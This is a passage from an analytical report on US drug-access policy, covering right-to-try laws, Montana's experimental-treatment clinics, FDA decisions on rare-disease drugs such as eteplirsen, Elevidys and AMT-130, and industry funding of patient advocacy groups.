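Official figures took much longer to appear because the FDA did not finish the rule on company reports until September 2022. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for the period from May 2018 to the end of 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. The total is 21 drugs, or fewer if a company supplied the same drug in more than one period.

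Patients use expanded access far more often than right-to-try. In the fiscal years 2019 to 2023, the FDA received 17,964 single-patient requests for expanded access and granted 17,806, or 99 per cent. The right-to-try figures count drugs rather than requests, so the two are not directly comparable. But even if 100 people had received each of the 21 drugs, the total would be 2,100, less than an eighth of the expanded-access figure.

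Trump has repeatedly said that the Act saved thousands of lives. Even a total of 2,000 would require each drug provided under the Act to have saved about 95 people on average. The White House gave FactCheck.org no evidence for the claim, and the Goldwater Institute said privacy laws prevented it from tracking the Act's use.

The FDA's annual reporting form, *Right to Try Reporting Requirement* (2023), requires companies to state how many patients they treated and what serious side effects those patients suffered. The agency's public table omits both, and the agency did not answer FactCheck.org's request for the number of patients. Even the full reports would not show how many patients asked for treatment and were refused, or whether the treatment helped anyone, because companies have to report harms but not benefits.

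The 99 per cent approval rate similarly excludes everyone whom a company turned away, because a doctor applies to the FDA only after the company has agreed to supply the drug. The rate shows that the FDA seldom blocks requests it receives, but not that patients who want experimental drugs usually get them. Lurie said that companies are "by far" more likely to refuse than the FDA is, though nobody publishes a count of their refusals.

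In a survey of 238 community oncologists, about 46 per cent had tried to get a drug through expanded access and 14 per cent, or about 33 doctors, had tried through right to try. Doctors have therefore tried to use the law more often than the handful of publicised cases would suggest, but the survey figure does not show how many succeeded.

### The supporters' reply

Jeffrey Singer, a doctor at the libertarian Cato Institute, supported the Act but now says it has failed in practice. In Reason's *Patients Have a Right To Try. Why Can't They Use It?* (2026), he blames the caution of companies, hospitals and doctors. He says companies worry about costs and lawsuits, and above all about upsetting the FDA, which will decide whether they can sell the drug. In his view, the FDA discourages companies from honouring the right even without refusing anything, so low use does not show that patients don't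 want it.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The FDA's table shows that, through 2024, reviewers had not used outcome data from any right-to-try drug in deciding on an application. If fear of how the FDA would use that data had been the main obstacle, the Act's protection should have attracted more companies. Alison Bateman-House, who studies early access at New York University, offers a simpler explanation. A company that wants the FDA's approval gains little by avoiding the agency when it gives the drug away, and it may benefit from the agency's advice. Scarce supplies and the cost of making extra doses would deter companies under either system.

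Singer does not want to force companies to supply drugs. He argues that patients should decide which risks to accept, a decision now left to regulators. If he is right, right-to-try laws matter however few people use them, just as press freedom matters even though few people publish newspapers.

The argument for removing the FDA's veto is serious, but doing so added little to a dying patient's freedom, because the agency refused only 158 of nearly 18,000 requests in five years. Removing the veto also deprived the patient of the reviewers' judgement about how likely the drug was to work.

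Supporters such as Singer also credit the campaign with helping patients indirectly, by making expanded access better known and pushing the FDA to simplify its form. Annual single-patient requests roughly tripled between 2010–15 and 2019–23, though the covid pandemic probably accounts for some of the rise. The FDA announced the simpler form in 2015, three years before the federal Act, so any credit the campaign deserves for the change belongs to its work in the states.

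The economist Stephen Moore writes in *Dying Patients Deserve the Right to Try New Cancer Treatments*, published by AMAC, a conservative association for older Americans, that patients who take experimental drugs help future patients by "acting as test cases". He proposes that doctors notify the FDA instead of asking its permission. Test cases help future patients only if somebody uses the results, and by the end of 2024 the FDA had not used them for any right-to-try drug.

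### Treatments made for one patient

Scientists can now design a therapy for a single person's mutation. The federal Act excludes these individualised treatments because it covers only drugs that have completed a phase 1 trial, and a drug made for one person cannot complete an ordinary one. The Act's supporters particularly want patients to get these treatments, and several states have passed laws for them that supporters call "Right to Try 2.0".

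Oklahoma's governor signed a right-to-try law in May 2026. According to Bartlesville Radio's *Right to Try, Oklahoma Style* (2026), it lets patients request personalised treatments from approved facilities starting 1 November. Insurers do not have to pay for the treatments, and families do not inherit the debt if the patient dies. In June, Congressman Andy Biggs introduced a federal bill, with a companion bill from Senator Ron Johnson, for patients with life-threatening or severely debilitating diseases who have no approved options left (Rossmann, 2026, *Biggs Introduces Right to Try Bill*). In July, Riley (2026), in *We saved our daughter overseas*, urged Congress to spare other families from having to travel abroad for treatment, as hers had.

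Losing evidence is less of a concern here, because nobody could run a conventional trial of a drug made for one person. The safety problem is worse, since no one has taken the drug before. The FDA can also act quickly in such cases. In 2025 it took about a week to clear a request from doctors in Philadelphia, who then gave a baby, KJ Muldoon, a gene-editing treatment designed for his mutation. Supporters of the new laws would need to show that the FDA is holding back other treatments like his, and that the cost of designing them isn't the main obstacle.

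### Montana's clinics

When Montana passed its first right-to-try law in 2015, the Goldwater Institute stressed that the law covered only people with a terminal disease who had exhausted conventional treatment and could not enter a trial. In 2023 the legislature removed all these conditions. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for states' rights, reports that the change passed the House 81 to 19 and the Senate 38 to 12.

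Two years after the wider law, the Montana Legislature passed *An Act Revising Laws Related to Experimental Treatments* (2025), which lets a company or doctor open a licensed clinic for treatments that have completed phase 1. The treatment must either still be in an FDA-approved trial or have a documented safety record from a qualified medical institution, so the state can allow drugs that the FDA is not overseeing. A clinic pays $10,000 to apply and must either spend 2 per cent of its net profits on free treatment for Montana residents or contribute the money to a fund for their insurance premiums. This bill was more contentious than the first, and the Electric's *Morals in medicine* (2025) reports that the House voted it down, revived it and then passed it by one vote.

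Much of the pressure for the clinics came from people who want to live longer rather than from people with a disease. Niklas Anzinger, an investor who runs a community in Honduras with its own gene therapy clinic, helped write the bill, according to Gizmodo. Dylan Livingston, head of a group that lobbies for longevity research, argued that rich Americans would buy such treatments abroad anyway, so the country might as well keep the money.

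Montana's final rules took effect on 25 July 2026. The Department of Public Health and Human Services' *Notice of Adoption* (2026) requires each clinic to use a review board of at least five people with no financial interest in the clinic, including a Montana doctor, a researcher and an ethicist. The board must approve each treatment and publish a yearly summary of results and serious side effects, which is more than the FDA publishes about right to try. But the clinic sets up or hires the board that judges its treatments. The department also rejected a suggestion to require consent forms to include information from the phase 1 trial, which may be the only evidence from humans.

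For some of these drugs, that evidence comes from tests in as few as ten healthy people, Hamzelou (2026) reports in *Montana’s plan to become an experimental medical hub just pushed forward*. A trial that small would probably miss a rare but fatal side effect.

The risk matters much more to a healthy customer than to a dying one. Suppose such a drug has a one-in-ten chance of working, roughly the proportion of drugs entering trials that eventually succeed. If it doesn't work, it has a one-in-a-hundred chance of shortening a healthy person's life by 30 years, an average loss of 3.6 months. By the break-even rule for early access, the drug would be worth taking only if it added at least 32 months of life when it worked. For a patient with a year to live, the same chance of death means an average loss of 0.12 months, so the drug would need to add only about one month.

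Science-Based Medicine, a blog that criticises unproven treatments, has long argued that right-to-try laws were intended as a first step toward weakening the FDA's power over drugs. Montana's record fits this argument, since each new law there removed limits that had made the previous one easier to accept. But that does not prove the original campaigners planned it, and most states still limit their laws to seriously ill people.

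Montana's review process had approved its first drug by early September, according to MATR's *First experimental drug approved under Montana’s new, controversial right-to-try law* (2026), which quoted a forecast of "double-digit submissions" over the next year. Hamzelou expected the first clinic to open around the end of 2026. Companies can set their own prices, but selling in Montana may still be illegal under federal law. The 2018 Act protects companies only when they treat people with life-threatening conditions, so a company that ships a longevity drug to Montana for healthy customers depends on the FDA choosing not to enforce its rules. The law firm Goodwin's *Could States Create Their Own Pathways to Access Experimental Treatments* (2026) lists this among the unresolved questions, along with whether taking part would harm a company's chances of ordinary approval.

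## Rare-disease campaigns for flexible standards of evidence

Many of the patient organisations that opposed the right-to-try bill in 2018, including the National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), wanted the FDA to keep its power over new drugs but to accept less evidence, or different evidence, when few people have a disease. US law counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. More than 10,000 conditions qualify, and together they affect about one American in ten, according to Straight Arrow News' *Physician tells Senate*.

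### Why small populations strain the usual standard

The size a trial needs to be depends on how large the drug's effect is compared with the ordinary differences between patients, which statisticians measure by the standard deviation. With the conventional 2.5 per cent chance of passing for a useless drug, and a 90 per cent chance for a working one, the number of patients needed in each group is about

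n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d² = 21 / d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation, 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5 per cent and 1.28 to the 90 per cent.

A drug with a modest but worthwhile effect might have a d of 0.3, so its trial would need 21 / 0.09, or about 233 patients in each group and 466 in total. Suppose that only 400 people in the country have the disease. Half are too young, too old or too ill to take part, and half of the rest live too far away or decline. That leaves 100 people, or 50 in each group. In a trial of that size, the drug would pass only about one time in three. To raise that chance to 80 per cent, the regulator would have to let about a quarter of useless drugs pass, which is close to the rate Montazerhodjat and Lo recommended for pancreatic cancer.

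Small trials are enough when a drug's effect is very large. If the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups differ by one standard deviation, 21 patients per group are enough. Babies with the most severe form of spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, usually die or need permanent ventilation before they are two. The first trial of the gene therapy Zolgensma showed that the treatment worked without using a placebo group. All 15 babies reached 20 months alive and without permanent ventilation, compared with 8 per cent of untreated babies in earlier records.

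Companies often make the same kind of comparison for drugs with smaller effects, giving the drug to everyone in the trial and using records of untreated patients as an "external control". This requires fewer patients, but the two groups may differ in ways the records don't show. Families who get a child into a trial may also get him better physiotherapy, and a boy who believes he is on a good drug may try harder in a walking test. Such biases can easily be as large as the effect of a modestly effective drug.

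Rare diseases also differ widely in how many people they affect. Capricor Therapeutics (2026), which is developing a treatment for Duchenne, estimates that about 15,000 Americans have the disease. About 30,000 have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerves that control the muscles. Trials with several hundred patients are difficult but possible in these diseases, so the arithmetic for 400 patients doesn't settle what the FDA should require for them.

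### The Orphan Drug Act

The first major rare-disease campaign was about money, because companies in the 1970s were dropping promising drugs that too few people would buy. Abbey Meyers, a mother in Connecticut, discovered this when a company stopped developing pimozide, an experimental drug that controlled her son's Tourette syndrome. She joined parents from other small patient groups, and Congressman Henry Waxman held a hearing in 1980 that attracted little attention. One of the few newspaper reports reached the family of Jack Klugman, the star of the television drama *Quincy, M.E.* In 1981 the programme broadcast an episode about Tourette syndrome and drugs that nobody would make, and Klugman testified before Waxman's subcommittee. President Reagan signed the Orphan Drug Act in January 1983. Later that year the families' coalition formally became the National Organization for Rare Disorders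 (NORD), led by Meyers.

The Act gave a company seven years in which the FDA would not approve the same drug from a competitor for the same disease. It also provided research grants, advice from the FDA on trial design, and a tax credit worth half the cost of clinical trials, which Congress cut to a quarter in 2017. Companies brought roughly ten drugs for rare diseases to market in the decade before the Act and have brought hundreds since, often at very high prices.

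The Act did not change the standard of proof, but the FDA already had some flexibility in applying it, and in 1997 Congress confirmed that the agency could accept one good trial with supporting evidence. In a 2011 study published by NORD, the lawyer Frank Sasinowski found that only 45 of the 135 drug approvals he examined for rare diseases other than cancer had met the conventional standard. Families therefore had reason to think that the FDA could be flexible when it wanted to be, and later campaigns have mostly sought that flexibility for a particular drug.

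### Eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne cannot make dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle fibres. Sarepta's drug eteplirsen makes cells skip a damaged stretch of the gene so they can make a shortened version of the protein. About 13 per cent of boys with the disease have mutations the drug is designed for.

Sarepta tested eteplirsen, its drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in 12 boys. Eight took one of two doses and four took a placebo, but after 24 weeks the company gave all 12 the drug, which ended the only randomised comparison. After three years ten could still walk, and the group walked about 150 metres further in six minutes than similar boys in European records. FDA reviewers doubted that the two groups were comparable. They also found that after three and a half years the treated boys' dystrophin had reached only about 0.9 per cent of a healthy person's level. Untreated boys with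 typical Duchenne can have as much as 3 per cent.

More than 50 people spoke in the public session when the FDA's advisers met in April 2016. Billy Ellsworth, a teenager in the trial, asked the agency not to let him die early. Parents described boys who could still open a bottle or climb into a car at an age when others could not. The advisers voted 7–6 that the dystrophin evidence did not justify accelerated approval, and 7–3, with three abstentions, that Sarepta had not shown the drug to be effective.

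Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, approved eteplirsen anyway that September, over the objections of her staff. The final data she relied on came from another 12 boys, whose dystrophin had risen from 0.16 to 0.44 per cent of normal. She thought even this small rise was reasonably likely to help. According to internal FDA memos, she had also said that Sarepta needed capital. Ellis Unger, who led the internal opposition, called the drug "a scientifically elegant placebo". The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, declined to overrule Woodcock. European regulators refused to approve the drug in 2018.

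The FDA ordered Sarepta to run a trial comparing eteplirsen's approved dose with higher ones and to report by May 2021. Sarepta had no result by then, while the drug sold for about $300,000 per patient per year. The agency meanwhile approved two sister drugs, Vyondys 53 in 2019 and Amondys 45 in 2021, based on dystrophin levels. BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs* reports that neither significantly improved boys' movement in the confirmatory trial, whose results came in November 2025. Sarepta has nevertheless asked for full approval of both, partly based on patients' medical records, and the FDA is due to decide by 28 February 2027. The trial results weaken the case for using dystrophin levels as a surrogate for clinical benefit, as all three approvals did, though they don't prove that eteplirsen fails.

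### AMX0035

The company Amylyx had a better trial for AMX0035, its combination of two existing compounds for ALS. The trial randomly assigned 137 patients to the drug or a placebo for 24 weeks. At the end, patients on the drug scored an average of 2.3 points higher than those on the placebo on a 48-point scale of everyday abilities such as speaking and dressing. The difference narrowly met the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a later analysis suggested that the drug also lengthened life by several months.

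The FDA at first wanted to wait for a larger trial. The ALS Association, which had helped fund the first trial with money from the Ice Bucket Challenge, and the patient-led group I AM ALS petitioned for earlier approval. About 50,000 people signed. Most people with ALS die within five years of their first symptoms, and patients told the agency that they would not live to see the larger trial's results.

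The FDA's advisers voted 6–4 in March 2022 that the evidence for Amylyx's drug was inadequate. At a rare second meeting in September, an FDA official asked whether Amylyx would withdraw the drug if the larger trial failed, and one of the company's chief executives said it would. The advisers then voted 7–2 in favour, and the FDA gave the drug regular approval later that month.

The larger trial, which enrolled 664 people, showed in March 2024 that the drug had no benefit on the same 48-point scale or on any secondary measure. Amylyx withdrew the drug in April, although it could legally have fought to keep it on the market, and offered to keep supplying it free to patients already taking it. Thousands of Americans had taken the drug, which had a list price of $158,000 a year and brought in about $380 million in 2023. The physical harm was fairly small, since the main side effects were diarrhoea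 and nausea.

The failure does not show that the FDA was wrong to approve AMX0035. For a person with ALS, a drug with mild side effects is worth taking even if its chance of working is low. The approval also did little to disrupt the larger trial, because the trial was well under way by then and many of its clinics were in Europe, where patients could not buy the drug. However, the trial enrolled 664 participants, so ALS is a poor example to support the claim that large trials are impossible in rare diseases.

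### Elevidys

Elevidys, also from Sarepta, uses a harmless virus to carry a gene for a miniature form of dystrophin into a boy's muscles. The single dose costs $3.2 million. In its first placebo-controlled trial, with 41 boys, Elevidys did not significantly improve movement. The FDA's advisers heard from families in May 2023 and voted 8–6 for accelerated approval, based on surrogate evidence that treated muscles made the new protein. Many reviewers disagreed because the protein showed only that the gene had reached the muscles. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA's biologics centre, overruled them and approved Elevidys for boys aged four and five who could walk.

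That October the confirmatory trial also missed its main goal. Among 125 boys, those on Elevidys scored only 0.65 points higher on a 34-point movement scale, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. They did somewhat better at getting up from the floor and walking ten metres. In June 2024 Marks overruled his staff again. NeurologyLive (2025) reports that he gave the therapy traditional approval for patients who can walk and accelerated approval for those who cannot.

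Two boys who could not walk died of liver failure in 2025 after receiving Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy. A 51-year-old man with a different muscle disease also died of liver failure that year after receiving another Sarepta gene therapy based on the same virus. In July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, telling families that it saw no new danger to boys who could walk, according to Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's updates to members (PPMD (2025)). Three days later it agreed to stop, and the agency soon let it resume treating boys who could walk. In November the FDA added its most prominent warning to the label and limited the therapy's approval to those boys. It also asked for a study of liver damage in 200 patients, according to CureDuchenne's notice to families, *FDA approves new safety warning and updated prescribing information for Sarepta’s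 Elevidys*.

The July suspension angered parents who were waiting for treatment, but some families had lost patience with Sarepta before anyone died. BioSpace's *Sarepta Saga Has ‘Gone on Too Long’ as Competitors Catch Up* reports that at a patient conference in 2024, Catherine Collins, whose son was 18, accused the company of taking families' money and "not giving us anything back, which is facts, data and science". She was asking for better evidence, much as the AIDS activists had in 1994.

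Sarepta had given Elevidys to roughly 140 patients who could not walk, so the two deaths amount to a rate of about 1.4 per cent. With so few deaths, the true rate could be anywhere from a fraction of 1 per cent to 5 per cent. Respondents in the 2021 Duchenne survey would accept a risk of death two and a half times as high as 1.4 per cent for ten years of slower disease, so by their standard Elevidys was worth taking if it had at least a 40 per cent chance of delivering that benefit. Nobody could say whether it did, because the FDA had approved it for these patients on the basis of protein levels.

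Sarepta now reports that after three years, boys given Elevidys who could walk at the start were declining about 70 per cent more slowly on two timed tests than similar boys in an external control group. The company gave Elevidys to the placebo group after the first year, so it can no longer make a randomised comparison. It is also testing an immune-suppressing drug, given before Elevidys, in about 25 patients who cannot walk. Sarepta Therapeutics (2026) expects the first full results early in 2027.

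### New rules and disputed rejections

The Trump administration forced Marks out in March 2025. His successor, Vinay Prasad, had long criticised approvals based on surrogate endpoints. Over the following year the FDA, under Prasad and its commissioner, Marty Makary, promised more flexible rules but was less flexible in several prominent decisions.

In September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published its Rare Disease Evidence Principles. They apply to diseases that have a known genetic cause, quickly lead to disability or death, have no adequate treatment and affect very few people, generally fewer than 1,000 Americans. A company that applies before its main trial begins can learn then that one trial, even without a comparison group, will be enough if it is supported by other evidence, such as laboratory proof that the drug corrects the underlying defect.

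The "plausible mechanism" route goes further and covers treatments designed for one patient or a handful, like the gene editing that KJ Muldoon received. Under draft guidance that the FDA issued in February 2026, the company identifies the abnormality that causes the disease, shows that its treatment acts on it, and confirms that the treatment has edited or reached its target. It then compares treated patients against good records of how the disease progresses without treatment and, for traditional approval, shows that the patients have improved. If the approach works for some mutations in a gene, the FDA may let the company add versions for other mutations without testing each one in a trial. The route is reasonable where the cause is a single well-understood defect and the improvement is plain. It offers much less to patients whose disease has several causes or progresses slowly and unevenly.

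Meanwhile the agency rejected or obstructed a series of drugs for diseases that were not quite so rare.

| Treatment and company | Disease | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Deramiocel, Capricor | Duchenne | Rejected July 2025 and November 2026 |
| SL1009, Saol | A rare mitochondrial disease | Rejected September 2025; resubmitted 2026 |
| Troriluzole, Biohaven | Spinocerebellar ataxia, which destroys coordination and speech | Rejected November 2025 |
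| AMT-130, uniQure | Huntington's disease | FDA withdrew its agreement to the evidence November 2025; agreed again in 2026; decision due 1 May 2027 |
| Bitopertin, Disc Medicine | A rare blood disease | Rejected February 2026; company to resubmit with a phase 3 trial |

Patient groups lobbied in Washington in the last week of February 2026. BioSpace's *Rare Disease Groups Lobby for Regulatory Expediency as Makary Defends ‘Rigorous’ Approach* describes a briefing that the United Mitochondrial Disease Foundation helped to organise. The foundation's president said that it supported rigorous standards, but that Congress had given the FDA other tools for very small populations. Two days later Jeremy Schmahmann, a Harvard neurologist, told a Senate committee that dealing with the agency was "like talking to a brick wall". Families affected by Huntington's, Duchenne and Sanfilippo syndrome, a form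 of childhood dementia, lobbied senators before a Senate budget hearing in May. Among them was Rachel Reising, who carries the Huntington's gene and whose father and grandmother died of the disease. She wrote in the Washington Examiner's *Americans with terminal diseases won’t survive more FDA delays* (2026) that patients were losing abilities they would never regain "while FDA bureaucrats dither".

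Prasad left at the end of April and Makary resigned in mid-May. Sources told CBS News that White House pressure over flavoured vapes had caused much of the friction around Makary's departure, so it can't simply be credited to the patients. The change in leadership still gave the groups better access. The new acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, met 15 rare-disease advocates within weeks, and the agency reopened several of the disputed cases, according to BioSpace's *Through flux and fluidity, FDA keeps coming back to rare disease* (2026).

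The case of AMT-130 shows how much can depend on who runs the FDA. Surgeons inject this gene therapy for Huntington's disease directly into the brain. In September 2025 uniQure reported that the disease had progressed 75 per cent more slowly over three years in 12 patients on the high dose than in matched patients from a database. In February 2026 Makary said on television that a treatment injected through a hole in the skull had shown no benefit in the randomised part of its trial, and most people took him to mean AMT-130. After he and Prasad left, the FDA accepted the three-year comparison as a basis for applying for approval. uniQure (2026) later reported that the slowing over four years was 44 per cent, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in seven if the therapy did nothing. Results on a simpler measure of daily functioning still looked good. Makary's doubts were more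 reasonable than his critics in the campaign acknowledged, although his agency had treated the company badly by agreeing to a plan and then abandoning it.

The friendlier FDA also turned down deramiocel, a treatment made from donated heart cells. Capricor said its trial of 106 patients had met its main goal of preserving arm function, but FDA reviewers said it had not, using the analysis specified in advance. In July 2026, after patients and their families had testified, the advisers voted 9–3 against approving the therapy for heart disease in Duchenne. Capricor then asked for approval for arm function instead. BioSpace's *Capricor’s regulatory odyssey for DMD cell therapy hits second FDA rejection* reports that the FDA refused that request in November. Prasad had left months earlier, so his hostility cannot explain the second rejection.

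A month before that decision, the agency had launched a Rare Disease Framework Initiative to make its flexibility more consistent. Karim Mikhail, who now runs the biologics centre, wants patients to help choose endpoints and say which risks are acceptable before a trial begins. He told BioSpace, in *FDA’s new rare disease framework aims to leverage patient voices*, that hearing from them at an advisory meeting is "way too late". NORD welcomed the plan. Diamantas supported it in FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026), claiming that nearly 95 per cent of rare-disease patients have no approved treatment. In its own announcement, the agency had instead said that only 5 per cent of rare diseases have one. The share of patients without a treatment is probably lower than 95 per cent, because companies tend to start with the more common diseases.

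Drug company executives at a NORD summit that autumn asked for proof that the promises would change decisions, and several speakers wanted a framework that would outlast the current administration. Soon afterwards, Diamantas resigned, effective 4 December, and Sara Brenner, a former deputy commissioner, became the FDA's third leader of the year, again in an acting role. Comments on the framework were due a week later.

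### Whether waiting is safer

Campaigners for flexibility argue that requiring another trial also harms patients. Schmahmann told the Senate committee that the new trial the FDA wanted for troriluzole would take five to eight years and that patients on placebo would die, according to Fierce Biotech's *'Like talking to a brick wall'*. Patients who lost the ability to speak or swallow during that time would not regain it once the drug became available. Suppose, hypothetically, that every four years half of the remaining patients with such a disease become too ill for treatment to help. After a six-year trial, nearly two-thirds of today's patients would be too ill to benefit from a good result.

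Companies may also never run another trial. Saol's chief executive said that his company could not run the one the FDA suggested, and Biohaven planned to abandon its drug if its appeal failed. Another company would probably take up a promising idea for a common disease, but if the disease is very rare, regulators who won't decide on poor evidence may never get anything better. This argument is hard to answer when the disease has a few hundred patients and the drug is fairly safe. It is weaker for troriluzole, which had failed in one large trial before Biohaven turned to comparisons with patients' records.

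Opponents of flexibility argue that approving a weak drug can harm later patients by making better drugs harder to test. In a disease with 400 patients, 100 people could join a trial. If half of them start taking a drug that the FDA approved on thin evidence and will not risk a placebo, only 50 remain for the next trial. That trial could reliably detect only an effect size (d) of about 0.9 or more, while a trial with all 100 could detect one of 0.65. A good drug with an effect between those sizes might therefore fail its trial.

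Gene therapy makes this worse, because patients develop antibodies to the virus that carries the gene. A boy who has had Elevidys probably cannot take a better treatment later if it uses a similar virus. Early treatment can therefore be as irreversible as waiting, even for a child who has no side effects.

There is less evidence that approvals based on weak data deter better drugs. The approval of Elevidys did not stop the company REGENXBIO from developing a rival. But REGENXBIO designed its main trial around protein levels, without a placebo group, which suggests that one lenient approval can lower the standard for later drugs. The approval of eteplirsen lowered the standard for its two sister drugs.

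Zolgensma is the best case for flexibility, because its effect was too large for chance or careful selection to explain. Eteplirsen is the best case against it, since after a decade of sales it is still unclear whether the drug helps. Elevidys supports both sides. Families knew it might harm their sons and many still wanted it, but the FDA extended it to the boys it was most likely to kill before anyone had shown that it helped them. The FDA's handling of AMX0035 is the easiest to defend, even though the drug turned out to be useless, because a trial large enough to show whether it worked was already running.

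The FDA now says it wants something similar for AMT-130. uniQure has agreed to a confirmatory trial of about 200 patients and plans to begin screening before the decision in May 2027. Two-thirds will receive the therapy, and the rest will receive ordinary care without sham surgery. The patients will therefore know which treatment they received, and the main measure is a rating of how well they manage work, money and household tasks.

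## Who speaks for patients and who pays them

The people who campaigned for AMX0035 and eteplirsen ranged from the staff of a large charity to parents who spoke only for their own sons. Regulators and reporters tend to call them all "patients", but the campaigners raise money in different ways, and some gain more from an approval than others.

### Kinds of patient group

Volunteer networks consist of patients and relatives, who now mostly find one another online. ACT UP was an early example. Such networks have few or no staff and need little money, so companies have little influence over them, but a few energetic members may decide what the group says. Large charities such as the Alzheimer's Association employ lobbyists and scientists, so they need more money. They claim to speak for millions of people, many of whom they have never consulted.

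Some groups mainly fund research, and a successful drug can make them rich. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation received royalty rights to ivacaftor and related drugs in return for its early support, and sold those rights in 2014 for $3.3 billion. It has spent heavily on research since. But until the sale, the foundation stood to earn more when insurers and patients spent more on the drugs, which gave it a financial reason not to complain about a price of roughly $300,000 a year.

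Single-drug campaigns usually end when the regulator decides on the drug. Either patients or the manufacturer can start one, and outsiders may not know which did.

Most of these groups want new treatments sooner, but groups of people harmed by a treatment usually want regulators to be more careful.

### Patients who asked for more caution

Essure was a metal coil that doctors placed in each fallopian tube to sterilise a woman without surgery. The FDA approved it in 2002. Some women suffered lasting pain or bleeding, and in some the coils broke or moved into other organs. A few of them started a Facebook group in 2011, which grew to tens of thousands of members and pressed the FDA to act. The agency convened its advisers in 2015, added its most prominent warning to the label in 2016 and restricted sales in 2018. Bayer, which by then owned the product, stopped selling it in the United States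 at the end of that year, citing poor sales. In 2020 the company agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to settle most of the claims from nearly 39,000 women, without admitting fault.

In England, three campaigns led to one government review. They were led by families who blamed Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test, for birth defects, mothers who had taken the epilepsy drug valproate during pregnancy without knowing that it could harm their children, and women injured by pelvic mesh implants. In 2018 the health secretary asked Baroness Cumberlege, a former health minister, to examine how the health system had treated them. That July, on her recommendation, the National Health Service paused most use of mesh for stress incontinence until hospitals met safety conditions.

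Cumberlege's 2020 report concluded that the system had failed to listen to patients for years. She called for a patient safety commissioner, compensation schemes, and compulsory reporting of company payments to doctors and hospitals. The government apologised and created the commissioner, but at first rejected the compensation schemes. The strength of the evidence varied across the three cases. Nobody disputes that valproate harms unborn children, but a government panel found in 2017 that the data did not support a causal link with Primodos, a finding the families reject.

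Groups like these usually form only after a product has hurt people. While a regulator is considering a new drug, the patients who want it may already be organised, but the people it will harm do not yet know that it will harm them. These groups also have weaknesses. Women who were happy with Essure had no reason to join the Facebook group, so its size could not show how often the device failed. Such groups may also rely on lawyers who take a share of any settlement.

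### How common industry money is

*Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of 104 national US groups with revenues of at least $7.5 million a year. At least 86 of the groups (83 per cent) took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. Thirteen of the other 18 published nothing about their donors. Only one of the 104 said it refused industry money. Thirty-seven groups had a current industry executive on the board, and 12 had one in a leading position, such as chair.

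Smaller groups take company money almost as often. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* describes a 2017 survey by Rose and colleagues, who wrote to a random sample of 439 group leaders and heard from 289. The groups' median revenue was nearly $300,000 a year. About 67 per cent received industry money, and 12 per cent of those got more than half their income from it, or about one in twelve of all the groups. Only 8 per cent of the leaders said they felt pressure to conform to corporate donors' interests. That figure is probably a minimum, because few people like to admit such pressure and some may not notice it.

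*Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (Fabbri, Parker and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 26 studies, nearly all from rich countries. The share of groups with industry money ranged from 20 per cent, among 61 Australian rare-disease groups, to 83 per cent in McCoy's study. The share of a group's income that came from industry varied even more. In one American study, only 15 of 594 groups got a fifth or more of their income from industry, whereas 13 European groups that worked with the European Medicines Agency got an average of 57 per cent in 2008. The International Alliance of Patients' Organizations, an umbrella body, got 98 per cent of its income from companies in 2022, according to *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement*.

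The newest American figures cover the patient and consumer representatives on the FDA's advisory committees. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) traced the outside roles of representatives who attended 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in a group that received drug-company money that year. At 11 per cent, the money came from the maker of the drug under review. One representative can decide a vote as close as the one on eteplirsen, but Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether representatives with these ties voted differently.

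### Whether funded groups take different positions

In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issued a guideline that urged doctors to prescribe fewer opioids for chronic pain. Lin and colleagues read the comments that 158 organisations had sent on the draft and looked up who funded each organisation. Healio's *Comments on proposed CDC guidelines lack transparency for conflicts of interest* (2017) reports that 28.5 per cent of the organisations took money from opioid makers. None of those mentioned the funding in their comments, though the CDC had not asked them to. Anson's *Bias and Conflict of Interest in Opioid Guidelines Study* reports that about 38 per cent of the opioid-funded organisations opposed the guideline. Combined with Healio's totals, that figure implies that about 12 per cent of the organisations without opioid funding opposed it.

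Many of the 158 were professional bodies, so Fabbri and colleagues obtained separate figures for patient groups. The table shows these figures alongside results from two other studies they reviewed.

| Position or measure | Groups with industry money | Groups without |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the US opioid guideline | 4 of 9 | 15 of 17 |
| Supported a bigger role for companies in informing European patients | 6 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
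| Supported broadcast advertising of medicines in Europe | 1 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| Average number of possible harms of mammography listed online, out of 17 items | 3.7 | 10 |

If funding had nothing to do with positions, a gap as large as the one over opioids would arise by chance about three times in a hundred. That is reasonably good evidence of a link, but it depends on how Lin and colleagues classified a few comments. Ziegler, in *CDC Guidelines Study*, notes that their two reviewers put about 6 per cent of the comments at opposite ends of the scale. If the reviewers misjudged even one of the five funded patient groups that opposed the guideline, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard.

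Ziegler, who has advised drug companies, also lists reasons to object to the guideline that had nothing to do with money. The CDC at first allowed less than a day for comments, and it based firm recommendations on weak evidence. Some of the objectors' fears were justified. Three of the guideline's authors later wrote that doctors and insurers had misapplied it, for example by cutting patients' doses abruptly, as O'Reilly reported in *How the CDC’s opioid prescribing guidance went astray*.

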